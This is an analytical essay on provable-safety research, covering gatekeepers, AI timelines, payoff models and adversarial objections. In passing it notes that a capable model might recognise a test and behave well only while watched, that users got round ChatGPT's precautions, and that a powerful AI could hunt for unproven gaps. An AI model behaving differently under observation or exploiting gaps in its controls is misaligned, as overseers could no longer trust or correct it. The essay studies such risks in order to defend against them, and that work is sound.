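# Does provable-safety research pay off before it is finished? Partial guarantees and uncertain AI takeoff

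## What provable-safety research is trying to build, and how long it may have

Provable-safety research aims to build AI systems with a mathematical proof that their effects will meet a stated safety requirement, or a proved upper bound on the risk that they won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gave the field its other name, "guaranteed safe AI", and set out the components such a system would need. Most safety work on today's AI models relies on testing instead. Developers and outside evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour, fix what they find, and decide whether to release the model based on the problems that remain.

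Provable safety is a long way from finished, and AI is improving quickly. If dangerous AI arrives first, the value of the research depends on what its unfinished parts can do by themselves.

### Proving things about a program

The field takes its tools from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. A very small program is enough to show the idea. This Java function returns the absolute value of a whole number, that is, its size without its sign:

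```
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

A specification is a precise statement of what the function must do. Here it could be that for every input x, the result is zero or more and equals either x or −x. The function violates this specification for one input in about 4.3 billion. Java stores the input in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. Negating it makes the arithmetic wrap round, and the function returns −2,147,483,648. A tester might try 5 and −5, get 5 both times, and then run a million random numbers, but those would have only about one chance in 4,300 of including the bad input.

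A proof covers all the inputs at once by splitting them into cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x and the specification holds. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, and the proof needs −x to be positive. This fails for the lowest value, which a verification tool can report as a counterexample. The programmer can then forbid that input or return a 64-bit number, and the proof works for all the remaining inputs. A computer could also just try all 4.3 billion inputs. But a function of two such numbers has about 18 billion billion combinations, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, while a proof by cases need not get much longer.

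The guarantee still depends on the specification. If the programmer had required only that the result be zero or more, a function that always returns 0 would have passed. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. Researchers call all of this the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real system but that the proof itself does not establish. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical properties of the underlying hardware.

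### From a program to an AI system

The specification above covers numerical inputs and outputs, but safety depends mostly on what happens afterwards, such as whether an instruction overloads a power line or a drug poisons a patient. Proving anything about these effects requires a mathematical model of the program's surroundings as well as of the program.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build their definition on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including the uncertainty. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and it should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition also requires the world model to cover every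 future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. They leave open how to contain the AI. In practice, something has to act on the verifier's result. This component is usually called a gatekeeper, and it lets an output take effect only if the verifier accepts it.

Suppose an AI system balances a power grid by proposing, every five minutes, how much each generator should produce. One proposal would send more power down a line rated at 400 megawatts.

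- The world model gives the resulting flow as 370 megawatts, plus or minus 20 for uncertain wind and demand.
- The specification requires every line to stay within its rating.
- The verifier works out the worst case, 390 megawatts, and produces a proof that the line stays within its limit.
- The gatekeeper passes the instruction on to the generators.

If the model's figure had been 385 megawatts, the worst case would have been 405. The verifier could not have produced a proof, so the gatekeeper would have blocked the proposal and left the grid on a conventional backup schedule. The blocked proposal might have done no harm, and using a cautious model means losing some performance this way.

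This approach works even if the AI is a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, because the guarantee applies to the AI's output. People don't have to follow the proof either, because a program can check it. Checking a proof is easy even if finding it is very hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

The world model is the weak spot. If the wind drops further than the 20-megawatt band allows, an approved proposal can overload the line even though every component works as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the grid, with an error rate of one in 100,000 per five-minute step, that probability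 falls from 99.7% over a day (288 steps) to about 35% over a year (105,120 steps). Both figures are lower bounds, since many modelling errors would do no damage.

The guarantee can be a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure or, where nothing better is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Standard test suites and automated attempts to break the system fall in the lower half, and strong guarantees begin at level 8.

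They argue that provable safety is worth the effort because testing can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its precautions within a day. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The analogy is a good argument for theory over trial and error but a weaker one for the full apparatus of provable safety, because bridge engineers reached that figure with load calculations and safety margins, without a machine-checked proof about everything a bridge might meet.

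### The full programme and its early results

In the full programme, the finished state of this research, powerful AI acts on the world only through outputs proved safe against an adequate model of that world. One can imagine an adequate model of a power grid, but a general-purpose AI also deals with people, companies and ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to model these accurately enough by hand, so machine learning would have to produce much of the model. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them.

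Writing the specification is just as hard. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the listener. A measurable proxy for harm may track harm well enough until a powerful AI optimises against it, but can then stop doing so.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be operating in a world that can be modeled accurately. This seems right, but it shows only that accurate models are possible, not that people will have one they can audit by the time they need it.

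Provable-safety research can produce three kinds of result before the full programme is complete. A partial guarantee is a proof that covers a weaker property, a shorter time or a narrower set of conditions than full safety would need, such as a proof that a self-driving car obeys a small core of safety rules whenever it is outside the situations its designers modelled. A verified component is a piece of software or hardware that has a proof, used inside a larger system that doesn't, such as a login mechanism that provably admits nobody without the right credentials. Narrow-domain deployment is the use of an AI system with a guarantee on one well-modelled task. The standard example is balancing an electricity grid, and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme is aimed at uses of this sort. Dalrymple and colleagues describe secure logins, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens,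 as "low-hanging fruit" with great near-term value.

No frontier model today comes with a guarantee in the strict sense, and all three components of one are missing: an adequate world model, an agreed formal specification of harm, and a verifier that could connect the two. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities discussed in April 2025 by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, some of them from the leading AI companies. It concludes that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet fully cover all the risks. It also defines verification loosely enough to include "qualitative" justifications that a system meets its specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues' definition would exclude. The looser definition is some indication of what the wider field thinks it can ask of general-purpose systems at present. Lifland, Halstead and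 colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, that companies are not on track to align the superhuman AI researchers they expect soon. Their judgement covers alignment by any method, with or without proofs.

### How long the work may have

Discussions of AI timelines often conflate three quantities. The arrival date is when AI reaches roughly human-level ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from that level to far beyond it. The development window is how long researchers have before the arrival of the AI their safety work is meant to make safe.

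Suppose AI becomes far superhuman at the end of 2031. Researchers then have five years for work aimed at far-superhuman AI, but their time for work aimed at human-level AI depends on when AI reaches that level. If it does so in October 2031, takeoff lasts three months. Researchers have almost five years to prepare for human-level AI, but only weaker AI to help them and no dangerous system to try their methods on. Everything they have installed by then gets its first real test at once, with no time for repairs. If AI instead reaches human level in March 2027, takeoff lasts almost five years. Researchers have only about three months to prepare for human-level systems, which can do real damage during the takeoff but can also help write proofs. A verified component that operators install in 2028 is useful from the first day, and its makers can correct it as they learn.

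Some forecasts date both the start and the end of a takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario they had helped to write. Progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, they calculated, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027, less than two years after they wrote, and last about a year and a half, until mid-2029.

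The most closely watched evidence on the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold rise each year. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The pace has picked up a little. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

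The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which suggests that recent doublings are real steps of about equal size.

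It is less clear what they are steps towards. A computer can check success on most of METR's tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a safety specification should contain looks more like these tasks than like coding.

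Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would mean a delay of about eighteen months if performance on real work improved as fast as on benchmarks. Naam finds that it improves more slowly, which would make the delay longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

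METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, estimates that the company's AI progress had been running at about twice its earlier rate, and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much research labour must have sped up to produce this. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the overall rate, perhaps two to three times. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, four to nine times, and by now perhaps tenfold, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the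 effect compounds, with better AI producing still better AI sooner, the takeoff would be fast as well as early.

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into dates. Their milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Different methods gave different answers:

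| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, using only runs that match METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

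All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a political decision to do so could give the research more time.

These dates deserve less confidence than the number of documents behind them might suggest. The METR assessment was the biggest single influence on the new forecast and the starting point for Cotra's reasoning, so the three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Estimates also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo,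 Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A window of a year or less and a window of several years are both serious possibilities, so nobody planning safety research can count on either.

### The argument in question

Supporters of provable-safety research can still defend it against a short window. Their argument has four premises:

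1. The development window may close before the full programme is complete.
2. Some results of the research arrive earlier.
3. Those results reduce serious risk on their own, without the rest of the programme.
4. The people who run the systems concerned can put those results into use in time.

So the research is worth doing even if the window is short.

Premise 1 is hard to deny on the evidence above, and the existence of verified software largely supports premise 2. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for instance, have called provably safe systems the only path to controllable general AI, and anyone who reads that as a demand for completeness will doubt premise 3. Premise 4 depends on budgets, regulators and the age of the equipment as much as on mathematics. Premises 2, 3 and 4 must also hold for the same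 results. A secure login mechanism may arrive early and go into use quickly but do little about the gravest risks from AI, while a formal specification of harm, which might reduce those risks a great deal, could arrive too late.

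## How the value of unfinished work depends on the way its parts combine

Premise 3 of the argument, that early results reduce serious risk on their own, depends on how value builds up as the work proceeds. Let x be the share of the total work that researchers have done, from 0 to 1. This share must be measured in labour or money rather than the number of theorems, because the last theorem can take as much work as all the others together. Let the payoff function V(x) be the value of what people would have if the work stopped at that point, on a scale where the full programme is worth 100. V(0) is then 0 and V(1) is 100, and the dispute is about the values in between.

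Payoff functions come in four basic forms. The formulas here are simple examples of each.

| Form | Formula | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100x | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Diminishing | 100√x | 50 | 71 | 87 | 100 |
| Increasing | 100x² | 6 | 25 | 56 | 100 |
| Threshold at completion | 0 until x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The payoff is additive when each part works without the others. If a hundred water companies each verify their own control software against ordinary faults, each company benefits whatever the others do. Each further part adds less if people do the most valuable work first, or if later parts guard against dangers that earlier ones have mostly removed. It adds more if the parts make one another more useful or easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of this in provable safety, because once researchers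 have satisfactory specifications and verification methods that scale, checking each new AI system should take much less work than checking the first.

Unfinished work can also have little value until it passes a threshold partway to completion. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes such a threshold in an economic model of automation. Because handing work between a person and an AI is costly, firms gain most when the AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row. Improving the AI at one step brings little benefit until it is good enough to make the longer chains worthwhile. Proofs might have a similar threshold where a verified program exchanges data with unverified ones, since engineers must still check everything that crosses the boundary.

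Additive, diminishing and increasing payoffs are all incremental, meaning that value grows as researchers complete parts of the programme. A threshold at x = 1 is all-or-nothing. The difference can be very small in practice. With a steeper curve such as 100x¹⁰, the payoff is formally incremental, but half the work is worth only 0.1 out of 100, which is almost no use to anyone who runs out of time at that point.

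### Sums, weakest links and products

Economists have studied how several people's efforts, or several tasks, combine into one result. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates three cases with a city's walls. If the defence depends on a wall's total strength, the builders' efforts add up. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls and the defence depends on the highest, only the largest effort counts.

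Under the weakest-link rule, which goes back to a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of shore. Once the sea comes over the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island. If nine people build to three metres and the tenth builds to one, everybody has one metre of protection, and the nine have each wasted two metres.

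Varian shows that when different organisations maintain the parts of a weakest-link system, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole. Adding participants makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one whose costs are very high. Under the sum rule, adding participants makes the system more reliable. So if protection across an electricity network follows the weakest-link rule, the company with the least incentive to adopt verified software limits how much the others benefit from it.

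Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) multiplies the qualities of the parts instead of taking their minimum. The title refers to the O-rings, small components whose malfunction in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, making a product takes n tasks. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the expected share of the product's full value that survives the task, and mistakes on different tasks are independent. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If quality halves on two of the tasks, expected output falls by 75%. The gain from improving any of the *other* tasks also falls by 75%, because it is multiplied by the same two halved qualities.

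A system of ten parts, each working with probability 0.9, shows how much the choice of rule matters when researchers can make one part perfect at a time.

| Rule | All ten parts at 0.9 | Gain from perfecting one part at the start | Gain from perfecting the last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (average of the parts) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weakest link | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

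In the product row, the system works with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Perfecting one part raises this to 0.9⁹, or 0.39, a gain of 0.04. When the other nine parts are already perfect, the same improvement raises the probability from 0.90 to 1, a gain of 0.10. Each perfected part adds more than the one before, but the payoff is far from all-or-nothing. Perfecting the first five parts raises the probability to 0.59 and achieves more than a third of the total gain.

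The gains are much less even if the parts start out worse. Ten parts that each work half the time give a working system about once in a thousand tries. Perfecting the first part adds about 0.001 to the probability that the system works, while perfecting the last adds 0.5. After five parts are perfect, the system still works only 3% of the time. The product rule is therefore nearly additive when the parts are almost good enough and nearly all-or-nothing when they are bad. If one part has a quality of zero, improving the others has no value.

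This may explain some of the disagreement about provable safety, even among people who accept the same rule for combining the components. Frontier models still lack all three components of a guarantee. Someone who counts the missing components as zero will conclude that progress on any one of them is worthless until the others exist. Others think testing and human judgement can stand in for a missing component, so they give it a value above zero and conclude that a proof elsewhere already has some value.

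According to Kremer, multiplying qualities can give diminishing returns as well as increasing ones. If output depends on a small enough power of the product, each part is still worth more when the others are good, but improving all of them together adds less and less. Kremer says that whether returns increase or diminish is an empirical question, and that the answer presumably varies by industry. The question is still open for AI safety.

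A planner who values parts one at a time can badly underestimate their combined value under the product rule. Perfecting any one of the ten parts adds about 0.04, which suggests a total of about 0.39, but perfecting all ten adds 0.65. Under the weakest-link rule, each part looks worthless on its own. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, find the same problem in decisions about automation. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may have to automate tasks in bundles or not at all.

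Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the US economy as a set of complementary tasks, so the scarcest task limits output even if every other task becomes infinitely productive. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at those tasks, about 87% of productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit of automation came from extending machines to more tasks. By analogy, proving something about a part of a system that has no proof yet would be worth more than repeatedly strengthening the proof for a part that already has one. This is only an analogy, and the estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they describe as "heroic".

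### Isolation, backups and the order of work

Engineers can sometimes change how the parts combine. Brooks points out that an owner in the island example could build a dyke around their own land. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. An owner who protects only their shore builds dyke equal in length to two sides of the island and depends on the neighbour to protect the rest. An owner who also builds a wall across the middle needs three sides of dyke, and stays dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour then protects the other half, using the same middle wall, the total is five sides of dyke, compared with four for the shore alone. With this 25% more dyke, each owner's part is worth something alone, so the problem is no longer a weakest-link one.

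Isolation does the same in software. A verified component has value by itself if it still meets its specification when the programs around it fail, but it has little if its proof assumes correct data from programs that nobody has verified yet. Like the middle wall, isolation takes extra work, which may delay everything else.

Backups combine in yet another way, with diminishing returns. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two redundant components that each fail at most once in n tries, independently of each other. Both fail together at most once in n² tries, so two failure rates of one in a hundred give a combined rate of one in ten thousand. In 10,000 tries that would otherwise fail, the first component prevents 9,900 failures and the second prevents 99 of the remaining 100. Kremer gives the example of a second pilot, who matters less the better the first one is. If proofs are one layer of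 protection among several, a few early proofs could provide much of the benefit. But the layers have to fail independently, and two gatekeepers that rely on the same mistaken world model will approve the same dangerous instruction.

Real systems mix these rules, as Varian notes, and provable safety probably does too. A guarantee for one domain needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, so it is only as strong as the weakest of the three. The values of guarantees for separate domains may add up. If they do, the value of a half-finished programme depends on which parts researchers have finished.

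Suppose there are four domains: power grids, water supply, DNA synthesis and secure logins. Each needs its own verifier, world model and specification, which makes twelve pieces of work of equal effort, and each completed guarantee is worth 25. A team that finishes one domain before starting the next has two guarantees, worth 50, halfway through the work. A team that builds all four verifiers, then all four world models and finally the specifications has none at that point and gets its first only with the ninth piece. The second plan could save effort if one verifier can serve several domains, and it is a bad plan only for people who may have to stop early. The payoff function therefore depends on the plan for carrying out a programme as well as the programme itself, so a critic who calls provable safety all-or-nothing may be right only about some plans.

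Adding up the value of guarantees across domains is also easier to defend for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker can look for a domain that has no guarantee. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. Jones's examples are hacking the financial system and a virology lab.

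### Expected value when the window is unknown

The payoff function gives the value of the work at a known stopping point, but nobody knows when the window will close. The usual way to deal with this is to average over the possibilities:

Expected value = Σ P(T) × V(x(T))

T is a possible length of the window, P(T) is its probability, and x(T) is the share of the work that researchers will have done when it closes. The expected value of the work is the sum, over all possible T, of P(T) times the value of what would be ready by then.

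Consider an example with three possible windows: 2 years with probability 0.5, 5 years with probability 0.3, and 12 years with probability 0.2. These numbers and the values in the table are illustrative and don't come from a forecast. In the simplest case, the programme yields nothing until year 8, when it yields results worth 100. If there are early results, the cumulative value is 5 from year 1, 20 from year 4, and 100 at completion in year 8.

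| Case | Value if the window is 2 years | 5 years | 12 years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump at year 8 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Early results, completion at year 8 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Early results worth a fifth as much | 1 | 4 | 100 | 21.7 |
| Early results, completion after year 12 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Lump at year 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The lump at year 8 has an expected value of 0.2 × 100, or 20, despite an 80% chance of arriving too late. An all-or-nothing programme can therefore be a reasonable bet on a long window, even without early benefits. Its supporters need to show that long windows are likely enough, and the eventual benefits large enough, to justify the cost.

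Early results raise the figure to 28.5. Of the extra 8.5 points, 6 come from the five-year window and only 2.5 from the two-year window. The two-year window is the most likely of the three, but it adds less because there isn't much to use after two years. On these numbers, early results help mainly if the window is of medium length.

Dalrymple and colleagues have something like this in mind when they call for an "anytime" portfolio of research, which would offer the best feasible protection at every stage. They say that provably compliant cybersecurity, verified sensors and remote kill switches may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not, and would be useful on their own. They don't estimate how useful these would be, and the comparison depends heavily on that. If the early results are worth a fifth as much (cumulatively 1, then 4), the expected value is 21.7, barely more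 than for the lump alone. Showing that some results will arrive early (premise 2) adds little support to the argument unless those results also remove a good deal of risk (premise 3).

Pursuing early results can do harm. If it takes up the time of the people who would have finished the programme, and completion slips past year 12, the expected value falls to 12.5, which is worse than ignoring early results altogether. The acceptable risk of such a slip depends on the size of the early payoff. With the original values, early results are worth pursuing if the chance of a slip is below about 53%, but that limit falls to about 9% if the values are a fifth as large.

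Bringing the lump forward to year 4 gives 50, because the programme is then useful in the five-year window as well as the twelve-year one. That is far more than the early results add in any of the other cases. Adding an early result worth 5 from year 1 would bring the total only to 52.5, since it would matter only if the window were two years. On these numbers, halving the time to completion would be worth more than a good set of early results, though it would still leave a 50% chance of having nothing when the window closes.

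Because the example has only three possible windows, a delay from year 8 to year 11 does not reduce the expected value. With a realistic spread of windows, every year of delay would reduce it. The example also assumes that researchers work at the same pace whatever the window, but AI good enough to close the window in two years might also do much of the proving. If it brought the work to its year-4 stage within those two years, early results would be worth 20 instead of 5 in the two-year window, and the expected value would rise from 28.5 to 36.

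Fast progress in AI can also reduce the value of a part. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had planned to select a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities its Safeguarded AI programme would need. It abandoned the plan shortly before applications closed because it now expected many of those capabilities to become available soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The team could have succeeded and still added little. V should therefore include only what people would otherwise have lacked, which depends on how quickly others make progress.

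### Commercial value and protection from catastrophe

The calculation so far has treated value as one quantity, but early results can bring at least two kinds that people often confuse. One is commercial or scientific, such as a cheaper electricity supply, fewer software faults or a better proof tool. The other is a lower chance of catastrophe from powerful AI. A programme can add commercial or scientific value at each stage without reducing the risk of catastrophe until it is complete.

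In its original plan for Safeguarded AI, ARIA expected a gatekeeper both to reduce the risks of frontier AI and to open up commercial uses where reliability matters. It wanted to show, in at least one narrow domain, that AI with a guarantee could outperform existing operations where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. An electricity company that saves fuel with a guaranteed controller gets the commercial benefit on the first day, but the controller does nothing to restrain a general-purpose AI somewhere else. As ARIA later summarised the original plan, economic success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and this would reduce the risk. Each step is plausible, but the demonstration would provide only the economic success, and the rest depends on persuading companies and governments.

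In the worked example, suppose that the early values of 5 and 20 are purely commercial and that catastrophic risk falls only at completion. Expected risk reduction is then 20, the same as without early results, so treating 28.5 as a measure of safety overstates the reduction by 8.5. If completion slips past year 12, the commercial value is still 12.5 and the programme has results to show its funders in every window, but the risk reduction is zero.

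An early result can also reduce risk without earning money. A DNA synthesiser that provably will not make certain pathogens might bring its manufacturer no extra sales, and could even lose it some, but it closes off one route to a catastrophe as soon as laboratories install it. Revenue would therefore understate its early value.

Commercial and scientific results can still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly by bringing the completion date forward. Revenue can pay for more researchers, and a better proof tool speeds up all the work that uses it. But paying customers want maintenance and new features, which take up the same scarce experts' time. If the early results have no direct effect on risk, a one-in-ten chance that they bring completion forward from year 8 to year 4 adds 3 points of expected risk reduction, while a one-in-ten chance that they delay it past year 12 subtracts 2.

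## The argument that only a complete guarantee helps

Storms and worn parts do not search a defence for its weakest point, but an attacker does. Powerful AI could be the attacker or could help a human one. This is the main reason to think that provable-safety research will do little against catastrophe until it is complete. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A capable adversary will find any weakness that the proofs do not cover.
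- One open route is enough for a catastrophe.
- Developers without guarantees will deploy their AI anyway.
- An incomplete programme therefore removes little of the risk.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, provide much of the material for the premises, though they do not draw the conclusion.

### Weaknesses that the proofs do not cover

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they infer that a safety property with no proof can be violated. A powerful AI may find a way to violate it, and a malicious one would use it. For a finite machine, a simpler argument gives the same result. A list of every state the machine can reach is a proof of safety if it contains no forbidden state, and if it does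 contain one, the path to that state is an attack.

This shows that a proof of safety exists in principle for a safe machine, but not that anyone can find it or write it down. A single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and even the shortest proof about a large system may be too long to use. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody has proved that it is.

In later comments, Omohundro relies on the more practical claim that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Testing gives good statistical bounds if the eventual users behave like the testers, but attackers look for odd inputs, such as a string too long for the memory set aside for it, which can give them access to memory they should not reach. Arbital's wiki article *AI safety mindset* also takes computer security as its model, because defenders there face intelligent adversaries who hunt for any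 flaw. Omohundro adds that programmers who are confident in their code have some argument for it in their heads. A formal proof tends to be only four to ten times as long as the informal argument, so once AI can do the formalising, there will be little excuse for leaving out the proof.

One objection is that if the chosen safety property is stricter than necessary, a system without a proof may still be safe. Peter McCluskey, who found the strategy plausible in the review *Provably Safe AI* (2023), expects people to ask for properties that do not quite match their needs.

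A more serious problem is that the premise, taken literally, also counts against a complete guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose someone proves from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. The proof is correct about the diagram, but the program can still change the cell on the physical chip with a "rowhammer" attack. It rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters the protected cell without anything writing to it.

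Every guarantee has a trusted base, and an adversary who finds everything left unproved will also find the faults in that base. Tegmark and Omohundro want to narrow the gap with mathematical models of the hardware and the attacker, and with devices that sense tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so they ask for proof that the device will detect every physically possible attack. Omohundro would also add to the axioms some assumptions of physics that nobody can yet derive, and watch for AI powerful enough to break them.

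So even the full programme leaves some risk, and its supporters cannot dismiss a partial guarantee just because it also leaves some. The comparison depends on how much each leaves uncovered and how hard those gaps are to exploit.

### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in 2024. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about a physical machine is really a proof about a simplified model of it. Nobody has a proof that a drone will never crash or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson thinks several would already exist if they were remotely practical.

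Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, so perfect verification would not reduce the other 80%.

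These figures support the value of a partial guarantee more strongly than Dickson's use of them suggests. If each failure has a single cause, removing the software failures would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%, which any space agency would welcome. Partial guarantees therefore bring incremental benefits when nobody is attacking the system.

The figures are shares of past accidents, so we can't infer from them how much verification would help against an attacker. An attacker who can choose among all the causes of failure might avoid the verified software and use another cause, in which case the verification would achieve nothing. But an attacker may be unable to bring about most of the causes that make up the 80%. Someone working over a network can exploit a software bug but usually can't install a defective transistor. For that attacker, software could be far more than 20% of the opportunities.

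Dickson also objects that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation is also missing. Google researchers took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, customers would still have to check that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

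Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. Nobody, he says, was proposing to work out automatically which DNA is safe. This approach needs no simulated body, because comparing a sequence with a list is easy to specify. But the board would still have to make the biological judgement, and a laboratory with a legitimate reason to make an unlisted sequence would have to wait. The gatekeeper guarantees that the machine makes only listed sequences, and the problem of matching the proof to the machine remains.

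Dickson concludes that people should look beyond formal verification for solutions to the most serious AI threats, and doubts that AI will help with the modelling in time. But Dickson expects verified code to matter for power and water treatment plants, which AI may soon run. Dickson and Omohundro therefore agree that some early results would be useful, but disagree about whether those results are relevant to the most serious threats.

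### When closing nine routes out of ten helps

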